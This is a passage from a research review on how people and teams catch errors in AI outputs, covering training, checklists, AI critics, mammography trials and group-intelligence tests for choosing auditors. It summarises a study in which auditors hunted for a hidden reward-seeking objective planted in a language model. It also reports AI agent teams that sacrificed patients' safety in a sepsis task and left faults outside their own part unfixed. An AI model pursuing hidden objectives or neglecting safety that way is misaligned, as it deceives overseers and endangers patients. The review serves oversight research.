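|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
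| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. If this is right, oversight by the same people will become less useful as AI systems improve, unless they have information or skills that the AI lacks.

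Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). People and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), though this estimate rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results because few researchers had measured the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the work. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have introduced errors.

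These averages measure overall performance, but oversight often has a narrower aim, such as preventing serious harm. A reviewer who stops one fatal overdose but wrongly rejects ten harmless outputs has done the job well, even though the wrong rejections lower average accuracy.

### Groups that check an AI's advice

The main experiment on groups used a task that is very hard to do well. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a program American courts have used for this purpose. Ninety-three people decided alone. Another 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three that discussed each case by text chat until they agreed. COMPAS was right for only 57% of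 the defendants in the pool.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions rejected (catch rate) | 47% | 32% |
| Correct predictions rejected (false alarms) | 37% | 24% |
| Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these rates | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Final decisions that were right | 55% | 58% |

Groups were less willing than individuals to disagree with the program, so they caught fewer of its errors but also rejected fewer of its correct predictions. They were no worse at telling good predictions from bad ones. Their d′, which measures this ability, was almost the same as the individuals', and the small difference in accuracy was not significant.

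Judging from the chat logs, one reason may be that some groups used the program to settle arguments (one participant asked, "should we go with the machine?") and others opened the discussion with its prediction. Groups whose members had different ways of judging defendants agreed with the program less often, but they weren't more accurate either, so this too looks like a change in willingness to disagree.

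Both d′ values are very low, compared with 1.8 for Team A in the earlier example. Whether somebody will reoffend depends on events that haven't happened yet, and a short profile contains few clues to them. Discussion can't help a group catch an error if none of its members can see it.

#### An experiment with the opposite result

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles, where anyone who works through the problem can see an error. Master's students solved 19 puzzles with advice from a simulated chatbot that was wrong on six. Twenty-two students worked alone with the chatbot, and others worked in teams of four. Teams showed less automation bias, meaning they were less likely to drop a correct answer for the chatbot's wrong one. They also got 75% to 79% of the puzzles right, compared with 69% for individuals.

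The sample is tiny. The paper reports six teams, but its statistics imply seven, and each team saw only six wrong answers. Still, there are good reasons why the result might differ from that of Chiang and colleagues. A student who has solved a puzzle can show the others why the chatbot is wrong, while nobody can prove that a defendant won't reoffend. The students also committed to an answer before seeing the chatbot's, so each team began with several independent opinions, whereas the people judging defendants saw the program's prediction from the start.

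Teams that talked before seeing the chatbot's answer were less easily misled than teams that saw it first, but they were also slower to accept good advice. They ended up slightly less accurate, perhaps because they had only a minute left to consider the chatbot's answer.

Working in a team may also change how much people check. Nizamani and Nizamani (2026), in *Less Deliberate in Teams*, followed students through six assignments. The share who ran tests on AI-written code fell by 19 percentage points when they worked in teams. This could be social loafing or a sensible division of labour. If one member tests everybody's code, most members will report running no tests even though all the code has been tested. The study didn't measure how many errors got through.

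### Teams that audit a whole model

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an experiment that is closer to professional AI auditing. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to give answers it predicted would get high ratings from the programs used to score AI outputs, even if users wouldn't want those answers. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that the scoring programs rated this highly. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes.

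Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer would.

The fourth team's failure doesn't show that it was worse at auditing, because it had less access than the other three and might have succeeded with the same material. Those three teams all succeeded, so there is no difference in their results for ability to explain. The result also doesn't firmly establish that access made the difference. If one team was going to fail for some unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

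The game was also a planted-error test with only one error, the hidden objective. A team that found it would have a measured catch rate of 100%, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 3%. To compare the teams' abilities, the researchers would have needed to give them equal access to many models with different hidden objectives.

### Which teams are better?

Research on groups and AI is still sparse. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju write in *When in Doubt!* that understanding of how people make decisions together with AI is limited. The experiments by Chiang and colleagues and by Natali and colleagues compare groups with individuals, but they don't test whether some groups are reliably better than others.

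Neither experiment could have answered that second question. Each group judging defendants saw six cases, and the program got between two and three of them wrong on average. That is far too few errors to compare teams, because one group might catch all of its errors and another none by luck. None of the experiments described here gave several human teams the same large set of AI errors, with the same access and time, and then retested them to see whether the same teams did better again.

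## What helps reviewers and teams catch more errors?

An organisation can improve its review team without knowing which teams are best at finding errors. It could train the reviewers, give them a checklist, put one person in charge or supply an AI tool. Researchers have tested versions of all these, but only some studies counted the errors people caught, and even fewer counted false alarms.

### Training individual reviewers

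The best trial of training, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), randomly assigned 609 people who review research papers for the BMJ, a medical journal, to a one-day workshop, a package to study at home, or no training. Over several months, reviewers received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors that the researchers had inserted. On the first paper, before any training, reviewers found on average about 2.6 of the nine major errors (29%).

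| | No training | Workshop | Home study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper, two to three months after training | 2.13 (24%) | 2.96 (33%) | 3.14 (35%) |
| Major errors found in the third paper, about six months later | 2.71 (30%) | 3.18 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |
| Reviewers who recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

Training raised the catch rate by roughly ten percentage points at first, and trained reviewers didn't take significantly longer over each paper. By the third paper, the gain had shrunk to five to seven points and was no longer significant after adjustment for reviewers' earlier scores.

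Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, is slightly more positive. It reports that trained reviewers found 0.55 more errors out of nine than untrained reviewers, with a plausible range of 0.20 to 0.90. But this figure comes from a single trial in which untrained reviewers found 2.7 errors, so it is probably the same result as for the BMJ trial's third paper. Training likely has a small lasting benefit, but only one trial supports this.

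The trial can't show whether training improved reviewers' sensitivity. All three papers deserved rejection, so the higher rejection rates after training could equally reflect a real gain in skill or more suspicion of every paper. To tell these apart, the researchers needed to include some sound papers and count false alarms.

The catch rates may also understate what reviewers can do, because some probably stopped looking once they had enough reason to reject a paper. That makes sense for a journal reviewer, but programmers checking AI-written code have to keep going, because the company will fix only the faults they report.

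Longer training might work better. Schroter and colleagues cite research in which people with extended training in statistics and epidemiology wrote better reviews, although these people may have been more able or more interested to begin with. Some errors are also much easier to notice than others. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns people to treatments, and were especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. Teaching people about the errors they tend to miss may therefore help more than a short general course.

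### Training people to work as a team

Airlines train crews to share information, coordinate under pressure and speak up about problems. Hospitals have also adopted this training, called crew resource management. It could help with faults that people notice but don't report. If the three programmers had reported every fault they recognised in their first batch, their catch rate would have been 75% instead of 60%.

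Team training seems to improve teams' work in general. McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance*, pooled controlled studies and found that training raised team performance by 0.58 standard deviations, after they removed five extreme results. This means an average trained team would do better than about 72% of untrained teams. However, 25 of the remaining 45 results came from laboratory experiments, and only four came from aviation and two from health care. The studies also measured performance on each team's own task, which was seldom finding errors.

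Meta-analyses of crew resource management mostly measure something further from a catch rate:

- O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Crew resource management training effectiveness*, analysed 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge.
- O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, found a large effect on the behaviour of acute-care teams (1.25 standard deviations) but insufficient evidence of any effect on patients' outcomes.

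Results for patients look better in *Saving Lives* (Hughes, Gregory and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis of team training across health care. It found that training could reduce medical errors by 19%, according to Infection Control Today's *Team-Trained Healthcare Staff Can Reduce Patient Deaths by 15 Percent*. But this counts errors that teams made, and a team that communicates well may make fewer errors without getting better at spotting other people's. A later review, *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments*, rated the certainty of the evidence on clinical results as low to very low. Team training may well get people to voice their doubts, but a manager can't use these analyses to estimate how many more errors a team would catch.

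### Checklists

A checklist can prompt people to look for something they would otherwise forget, such as a deleted safety check. Just reminding them that one exists doesn't seem to do much. Cochrane found two trials, covering 421 manuscripts, in which journals emailed reviewers to remind them to use a reporting checklist. The manuscripts reported about two percentage points more of the required items, which could be due to chance. This is also an indirect test, because the authors still had to act on whatever the reviewers noticed.

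A more demanding approach had better results. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers trained to use an online checklist tool for clinical trial reports detected inadequate reporting more accurately than journals' usual review process. However, the study didn't randomly assign reviewers to use the tool, and the juniors differed from ordinary reviewers in several ways, including their training and narrower task. They judged only the reporting, while ordinary reviewers also judge a paper's originality and importance. Concentrating on one kind of fault may have helped as much as the checklist did.

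Research on American debt cases also suggests that an explicit checklist may help reviewers catch more errors. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can order payment by default, but only if the creditor's documents meet a list of legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 92 requests for such orders in Los Angeles. Six had defects serious enough to require rejection, but the court had granted all six. Law students who worked through an explicit list of the requirements rejected eight of 11 similarly defective cases. The list may explain only part of the difference, because the students also had up to ten minutes per case, compared with about four for court staff, and knew they were in a study.

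### Dividing the work

If three programmers split 200 changes between them instead of all reading every change, each change gets one reader, who has three times as long to read it. Whether splitting them catches more faults depends on why people miss faults. Suppose a programmer has a 70% chance of noticing a fault in one minute, and the same chance again in each further minute. One programmer who spends three minutes will then catch the fault 97.3% of the time, as often as three programmers who spend a minute each and miss faults independently.

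Extra time doesn't help reviewers who lack the necessary knowledge, so for difficult errors it may be better to divide the work by type of error. Suppose a batch of code changes contains ten security holes and ten wrong calculations. Anna catches 90% of the security holes and 40% of the wrong calculations in the changes she reviews, and Ben's rates are the reverse. If they split the changes at random, they catch about 13 of the 20 errors. If Anna checks every change for security holes and Ben checks every change for wrong calculations, they catch 18. The gain would be smaller if reading twice as many changes left them too little time for each.

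When two reviewers divide the work, there may be faults that neither is looking for. If Anna and Ben split the work by type of fault, each may assume that the other is looking for deleted safety checks. If they split the changes instead, both may miss a problem that arises only when two changes are combined.

### Making one person responsible

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with AI agents that shows how serious this problem can become and tests several remedies. The experiment gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of one manager and eight coders. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models. No people took part, so it is untested whether the results apply to human teams.

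In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they could not meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average to $1,445, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

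Teams sacrificed far more safety than single agents did. With the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it, apparently because the fault lay outside their own part of the job.

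The researchers then changed how the teams worked. These are the average improvements across all five models, compared with an ordinary team:

| Change | Increase in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points (not significant) |
| Written safety specification | 15 points |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 points |
| One agent working alone, for comparison | 24 points |

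Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole program. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. The lead, by contrast, was the only agent with that responsibility, and it had explicit authority to change any part of the program.

The evidence was weaker on a second task, building a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The safety lead helped inconsistently, and having both a lead and a written specification was again the most reliable. Diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others, also explained less of the gap between teams and single agents.

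The improvements in the sepsis task may have come partly from a lower threshold for treating all patients, sick or healthy. The experiment shows that a lead can make a team of agents take safety more seriously, but not that the team became better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

A lead might help people too. In the simulated chemical plant experiments, people checked less when they shared responsibility, and Gaube and colleagues recommend giving each overseer explicit tasks. The experts who checked an AI grader for Faas and colleagues wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for. But naming a lead could make everyone else check less carefully, as a very reliable first checker sometimes does. A company could test whether a lead helps by planting errors and randomly assigning leads to some of its review teams.

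### AI tools that look for errors

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested whether an AI model could help people review AI-written code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and used these to train a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

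People who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone, but their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They made more false or trivial complaints than people working alone, though fewer than CriticGPT. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so the tool seems to have done much of the searching while people filtered the results. This division of labour is useful, but it doesn't mean the reviewers themselves got better at finding bugs.

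Newer tools can check whole research papers. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers had planted in AI papers. People also examined 316 possible mistakes it reported in published papers and confirmed 83% of them.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, but pooling the systems' reports would increase them, as happens when any one of three programmers can reject a change.

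How often AI reviewers raise false alarms depends heavily on the kind of error they report. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran AI reviewers on clean copies of papers and asked a panel which of their reports were clearly false. Among the leading systems, 3% of reports about general issues were clearly false, compared with 30% of reports about mathematics in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers. Someone who can't check the mathematics would struggle to use those reports.

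#### People with an AI assistant

Tests of software alone don't show how well people use it. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment by Worledge and colleagues, who randomly assigned 66 law students to review debt cases with or without an AI assistant. The case files averaged about 55 pages. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommended a decision and quoted the passages it relied on, which software had first matched to the original documents.

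Students with the assistant were right about 5 percentage points more often and spent 26% less time on each requirement. The published rates for three levels of defect also make it possible to calculate how well students distinguished defective cases from sound ones:

| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught | 57 of 73 (78%) | 65 of 73 (89%) |
| Sound items rejected | 18% | 12% |
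| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Students with the assistant caught more defects and raised fewer false alarms. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 73 defects, some of them in cases that several students reviewed. The time limit may also have exaggerated the improvement. After ten minutes, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, which put slower reviewers at a disadvantage.

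Much of the improvement probably came from the assistant's own accuracy. On the date of the last payment, for example, students alone were right 78% of the time, the assistant alone 87%, and students with the assistant 88%. Students with the assistant did slightly better than either alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference from the assistant alone wasn't statistically significant. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students without the assistant had avoided.

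The students were checking documents from debt buyers. An oversight team that used AI to check AI outputs would face an additional risk, because both systems might make the same mistake. If the checker and the coding agent both misapply a security rule, a reassuring report from the checker could make the programmers less likely to notice the error.

### AI in breast cancer screening

The largest trial of AI-assisted checking took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk, used the score to send the image to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them.

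| | Standard double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The higher detection rate was statistically significant, but the 12% fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

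The detection rates count a cancer as missed only if it came to light within about two years. From the published rates, radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. That is 76 more with AI, but the number found between screenings fell by only 11, from 93 to 82. The other 65 cancers might have appeared at a later screening or never caused any harm. If the two groups had the same number of cancers, standard reading found only about 62% of them. The advantage of AI could therefore be larger than in the official figures, although finding a harmless cancer doesn't benefit the patient.

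The AI replaced many second readings, and its marks may have drawn radiologists' attention to cancers they would otherwise have missed. The trial had no group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the marks, so it can't separate these effects. It shows that the whole arrangement worked better, which matters most to a hospital, but it doesn't show that using the software made radiologists better at finding cancers without it.

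### Ranking the options

The table ranks these measures, and some from earlier experiments, by the strength of the evidence that they help people catch more errors. A measure can rank low because nobody has run the right trial yet. Naming a lead, for example, takes little effort, so a company that already plants errors could reasonably try it.

| Measure | Best evidence | Errors caught | False alarms, time and other costs |
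|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-supported screening | Randomised trial of 105,934 women (Gommers and colleagues) | 80.5%, compared with 73.8% | No more false alarms and 44% less reading, but AI replaced some human checks |
| 2. Short individual training | Randomised trial of 609 reviewers (Schroter and colleagues) | 33–35%, compared with 24%, then a smaller gap | False alarms unknown; up to a day of training |
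| 3. AI assistant that quotes its evidence | Randomised experiment with 66 students (Worledge and colleagues) | 89%, compared with 78% | Fewer false alarms and 26% less time, but some over-reliance |
| 4. Individual feedback, blinded second checks and extra planted targets | Small laboratory experiments | Usually more | Feedback and planting need known errors; second checks need more staff |
| 5. AI critiques of code | Comparison of paid reviewers with and without a critic (McAleese and colleagues) | More comprehensive reviews | More false or trivial complaints than people alone |
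| 6. Checklists | One favourable comparison without random assignment; reminders did little | Possibly more | Extra training and effort |
| 7. Team training | Many controlled studies of general performance (McEwan and colleagues) | Not measured directly | Staff time |
| 8. A named safety lead | Experiments on AI agents only (Srinivasan and colleagues) | Unknown for people | Possibly more false alarms |
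| 9. More equal speaking turns | Mixed correlations | Unknown | May take time from the person who knows most |

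## Could a group-performance test help choose or evaluate AI audit teams?

Suppose a company has 15 programmers who could audit its AI-written code, and it needs one team of three. It could form five teams, give them the tasks researchers use to measure the general factor, c, and choose the team with the highest score. Woolley and colleagues raised a similar use as early as 2010, when they asked whether a short test could predict how effective a sales team or a top management team would be in the long run. They have also suggested that companies could test existing teams, coach the ones that do badly or change their members, and give the best ones more important work. Rowe and colleagues quote these ideas in their 2024 study and call them premature.

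### The case for a group test

A group test doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as an AI error. To plant errors, a company first has to agree on an answer key, and the AI safety researchers in the TASTE study often disagreed about which proposals were better. A c test consists of puzzles, brainstorming, typing and similar tasks that already have scoring rules. If c is a general ability, the same score would also remain useful when a team switches from checking code to checking medical reports.

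The test is also quick. The tasks Engel and colleagues used took 64 minutes of a 90-minute session. Woolley describes an online version that people can take together from anywhere in the world. Carnegie Mellon University (2021) suggested that such measurement would help people assemble and structure better groups.

Testing people together may also reveal shared mistakes that individual tests miss. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams, whose members could see each other's forecasts. Two forecasters from the same team were both wrong 1.15 times as often as two from different teams. Having had the same training made no difference. In groups of three formed for the analysis from the most accurate tenth of forecasters, all three were wrong on 2.95% of questions, about 20 times the 0.15% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Three people with excellent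 individual records can therefore make a weaker team than those records suggest.

This is a good reason to test whole teams, but a weaker reason to test them with puzzles, because a c score doesn't show whether members share blind spots. Three programmers might do very well on every task in the test and still all miss the same security hole.

### A proposal from the alignment forums

*United We Align*, a research agenda posted on an online forum, proposes improving how people think together to speed up research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. It cites the 2010 finding that members' social perceptiveness correlated with c more strongly than their intelligence did, and concludes that coordination is probably the main bottleneck in research.

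The agenda describes six experiments, ranging from recruiting eminent scientists in other fields to modelling how parents bond with their children. The one closest to oversight would give several people different, slightly altered versions of a plan written by an AI system. Each person would improve their version step by step while communicating with the others. If they couldn't agree on a final plan, the original might have contained deception or manipulation. According to the agenda, a deception could survive this process, and using groups this way might be too slow and expensive.

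One reply dismissed Woolley's research and linked to a paper by Bates and Gupta that had failed to replicate it. The agenda's author promised to investigate. Bates and Gupta did find a general factor, but concluded that it was just the members' intelligence. Their result is a problem for the agenda, which assumes that coordination matters more than individual talent. Woolley's 2010 figures are also a weak basis for that assumption, because the gap between perceptiveness and intelligence as predictors could easily be due to chance.

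The agenda doesn't propose giving group tests to alignment teams. Its selection experiment looks for traits of successful individual researchers in their writing. In a trial run, the AI model GPT-4 correctly guessed which of two forum posts had been more popular, but a popular writer isn't necessarily good at finding errors. The agenda therefore gives a reason to study groups, but no evidence that a group test would identify good auditors.

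### What a correlation of 0.26 is worth

The best available estimate of the correlation between c and a group's performance on a later task is 0.26, based mostly on studies by Woolley and her colleagues. To see what this would mean for a manager, suppose that this correlation also holds for audits, that test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, and that the relation between them is linear.

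The share of variance in job performance that the test explains is the square of the correlation:

0.26² = 0.068, or about 7%

If the manager picks teams from the top fifth on the test, their average test score will be 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, because that is the average of the top fifth of any bell curve. Their expected advantage on the job is that figure multiplied by the correlation:

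1.40 × 0.26 = 0.36 standard deviations

The chance that a team above the median on the test is also above the median on the job is:

1/2 + arcsin(0.26)/π = 0.58, or 58%

Suppose teams catch 60% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Teams that score in the top fifth on the test would catch about 63.6%. In a batch with 20 errors, they would find an average of 12.7 instead of 12. About 11% of these teams would be among the worst fifth on the job, compared with 20% of teams chosen at random.

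The true advantage could be slightly larger, because the later tasks measured performance with some error. If their reliability was 0.64, c would correlate with teams' true performance at about 0.33 (0.26/√0.64), and the advantage would be 0.46 standard deviations.

But few managers can pick from the top fifth of a large pool. The company in the example has only five teams to choose from. The best of five teams scores, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is 0.30 standard deviations.

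The estimate of 0.26 is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.40:

| Correlation | Variance explained | Gain from choosing the top fifth | Chance that an above-median team is above the median on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 0.14 standard deviations | 53% |
| 0.26 | 7% | 0.36 standard deviations | 58% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 0.56 standard deviations | 63% |

Even this range is too narrow for a manager's purposes, because it describes the average across several tasks that differed a great deal. Based on the spread in Rowe and colleagues' 2021 review, the correlation for a new kind of task could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6.

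### Would the test work for auditors?

No published study appears to have compared teams' c scores with how many AI errors they catch. The closest evidence is weak. Performance on simple detection tasks is only modestly related to c, and video game teams with a higher c improved slightly less on a scale of detecting and correcting errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* recorded who caught each error in a team that included AI agents, but the team had only one human member, who took no group test.

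Professional auditors may also differ from one another less than the people in most c studies, who were students or members of the public. A test predicts less when everybody scores about the same. If c scores are only u times as spread out among auditors as in the original samples, a correlation of r falls to:

u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

If u is 0.6, a correlation of 0.26 falls to 0.16, and choosing the top fifth gains 0.22 standard deviations. Auditors could still differ widely in how many errors they catch, because some know much more than others about security or medicine. But c tests are designed to avoid specialist knowledge, so they wouldn't measure those differences.

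Individual intelligence tests have a similar problem. Rowe and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bell that found members' intelligence predicted performance better in groups with lower average intelligence.

#### When somebody leaves

A c score belongs to a particular set of people, so if one of the three programmers is replaced, the score still describes the old team. If a team's ability is just the average of its members' abilities, the old and new teams' abilities would correlate at about 0.67, because they share two of their three members. The old score would then correlate with the new team's performance at 0.26 × 0.67, or about 0.17.

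If c depends mostly on how well particular people work together, the old score could be worth even less. The more c measures something that individual tests miss, the less a team's score may apply after its members change. Rowe and colleagues (2024) similarly point out that a person's mental abilities are fairly stable across a lifetime, while turnover, absence, conflict and members' work in other teams change groups. The company could retest the new team, but would have to do so after every change.

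#### Audits mix different kinds of work

If the general factor appears only across tasks with right answers, as Graf-Drasch and colleagues propose, a c score would be a poor guide to the parts of an audit that depend on judgement. A company could score each kind of task separately, but each score would be based on fewer tasks and so be less reliable.

### What does a group test add?

A group test that predicts performance is still a waste of money if a cheaper test predicts it just as well. Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction from adding a new test to existing ones. For example, Rowe and colleagues cite reviews of research on hiring individuals in which intelligence alone correlated with job performance at 0.51, and intelligence together with ratings of conscientiousness at 0.60. Adding conscientiousness therefore raised the variance explained from 26% to 36%. Later research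 has questioned the size of such correlations, but the method of comparison is sound.

The original studies provide the strongest evidence that c adds predictive power beyond members' average intelligence. When Woolley and colleagues used both measures together to predict performance at checkers, c had a coefficient of 0.51 and intelligence 0.08. For the architectural design task, the coefficients were 0.36 and 0.05. The correlations from the checkers study imply that intelligence alone explained about 3% of the variance in performance, and that adding c raised this to about 28%.

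Rowe and colleagues argue in their 2021 review that such comparisons may understate how well intelligence predicts a group's results. Average intelligence counts every member equally, including one who does nothing, while the group's c score reflects only the people who did the work. If the same person also does nothing during the later task, c will predict the result better than average intelligence does.

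Researchers outside Woolley's group have found almost no evidence that group tests predict group performance better than individual intelligence does. In the 2024 study by Rowe and colleagues, group test scores predicted marks for group assignments only slightly better than individual intelligence did, and the sample of 30 students was too small to draw any conclusion from that difference.

How much c adds depends on how closely it is related to intelligence. If c correlates with job performance at a, intelligence correlates with it at b, and the two correlate with each other at s, then adding c raises the share of variance explained by:

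(a − b × s)² / (1 − s²)

Suppose the correlation between c and group performance (a) is 0.26, and the correlation between members' intelligence and group performance (b) is 0.28, the average from three older meta-analyses. In Woolley's first study, the correlation between c and members' intelligence (s) was 0.19, so c would explain 4.4 percentage points of the variation in group performance beyond the 7.8% that intelligence explains. If Bates and Gupta are right that intelligence accounts for about 80% of the differences in c, s is about 0.89, and c would add less than 0.1 points. Whether the test is worth buying therefore depends on what c measures, which is disputed.

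How much a group test adds might also depend on the type of work. Gimpel and colleagues cite research suggesting that members' intelligence has only a limited effect on tasks that require a lot of coordination, so a group test might add more there. But Blanchard and colleagues point out that in Bell's meta-analysis, the usual ways of classifying group tasks made no difference to how well intelligence predicted performance.

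#### Building a team from individual scores

Individual tests also let the company compare teams it hasn't tested. Fifteen programmers can form 455 teams of three, too many for the company to test, and if it tests five, it learns about only those five. With fifteen individual test scores, it can calculate an average for every possible team and put its three highest scorers together.

If intelligence follows a bell curve, the top three of 15 people average 1.31 standard deviations above the mean. Averages of three people vary less than individual scores, so this team's average would be about 2.27 standard deviations above the mean for teams of three. With a correlation of 0.28 between a team's average intelligence and its job performance, the team's expected advantage on the job is 0.64 standard deviations, about twice the gain from choosing the best of five teams on a c test.

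However, the correlation between intelligence and performance was only 0.06 in the studies that measured c, which would reduce the advantage to 0.14. The calculation also assumes that extra intelligence helps as much at the top of the range as in the middle, and Bell's finding gives some reason to doubt that.

### Could the company just hire more women?

The 2010 studies found a widely publicized correlation of 0.23 between c and the share of women in a group. The share of women would be a poor basis for choosing auditors. If it affects auditing only through c, its correlation with job performance would be 0.23 × 0.26, or about 0.06. A team with more women than the median team would then have about a 52% chance of above-median job performance.

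Later results don't agree on whether groups with more women score higher or lower. In the 2024 study by Rowe and colleagues, they scored slightly lower on the group test (a correlation of −0.17, which could be due to chance). Woolley and her colleagues attribute their own result mostly to social perceptiveness. An employer could measure that in each candidate, although the usual test of it partly measures vocabulary.

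Choosing people by sex is also generally illegal. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to hire people or assign them to jobs on the basis of sex, unless sex is a genuine requirement of the job. Employers can't justify discrimination by citing a real average difference between the sexes. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* that an employer couldn't charge women more for their pensions, even though women live longer on average. EU law also bans sex discrimination in hiring, with limited exceptions for measures that help an under-represented sex.

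Tests can cause legal trouble too. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company whose hiring requirements excluded far more Black candidates than white ones and had not been shown to relate to job performance. One requirement was a passing score on the Wonderlic, the intelligence test that Woolley and her colleagues used in their second 2010 study. A c test that relies heavily on English could disadvantage people who grew up speaking another language. An employer that used one might have to show that it predicts job performance, which nobody has yet done for AI audits.

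### Choosing, evaluating and diagnosing

A company might use a group test to choose a team, judge whether a team is good enough, or find out what is wrong with it, and each use requires different evidence.

Even a weak test can be worth using to choose teams if it is cheap and the company makes many choices. Some choices will still turn out badly, but the average result will improve if the test predicts performance better than the company's existing methods. That improvement only has to be large enough to cover the cost of the test.

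Evaluation is much more demanding, because the company wants to know about one particular team. Suppose again that catch rates average 60% with a standard deviation of ten points. Without a test, the company can expect a team's catch rate to be between 40% and 80%. If the team then scores 1.4 standard deviations above average on a c test, the range becomes 45% to 83%, which is almost as wide as before. The company therefore can't use the test to decide whether to trust this team with patients' records. To decide that, it needs to measure the team's catch rate and false alarms on planted errors.

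Using low scores as an early warning has the same problem. If the company coached or broke up every team in the bottom fifth on the test, only about 31% of those teams would be in the bottom fifth on the job.

A manager can't tell from a single c score why a team misses errors, but the activity logs from Woolley's online platform might help. If one programmer did nearly all the work in the test, the manager could look for the same pattern in real audits. The logs would provide only a clue, since people may divide up a typing task quite differently from a code review.

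The company can diagnose the problem more directly by planting errors, especially if it compares each programmer's own list of faults with the team's final report. It should then try a remedy and measure again, because a plausible diagnosis can still be wrong.

### The missing study

To find out whether c is useful for oversight, researchers would have to test how well it predicts teams' performance on a real audit. They would again need about 114 teams of three, preferably professional programmers rather than students, for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26.

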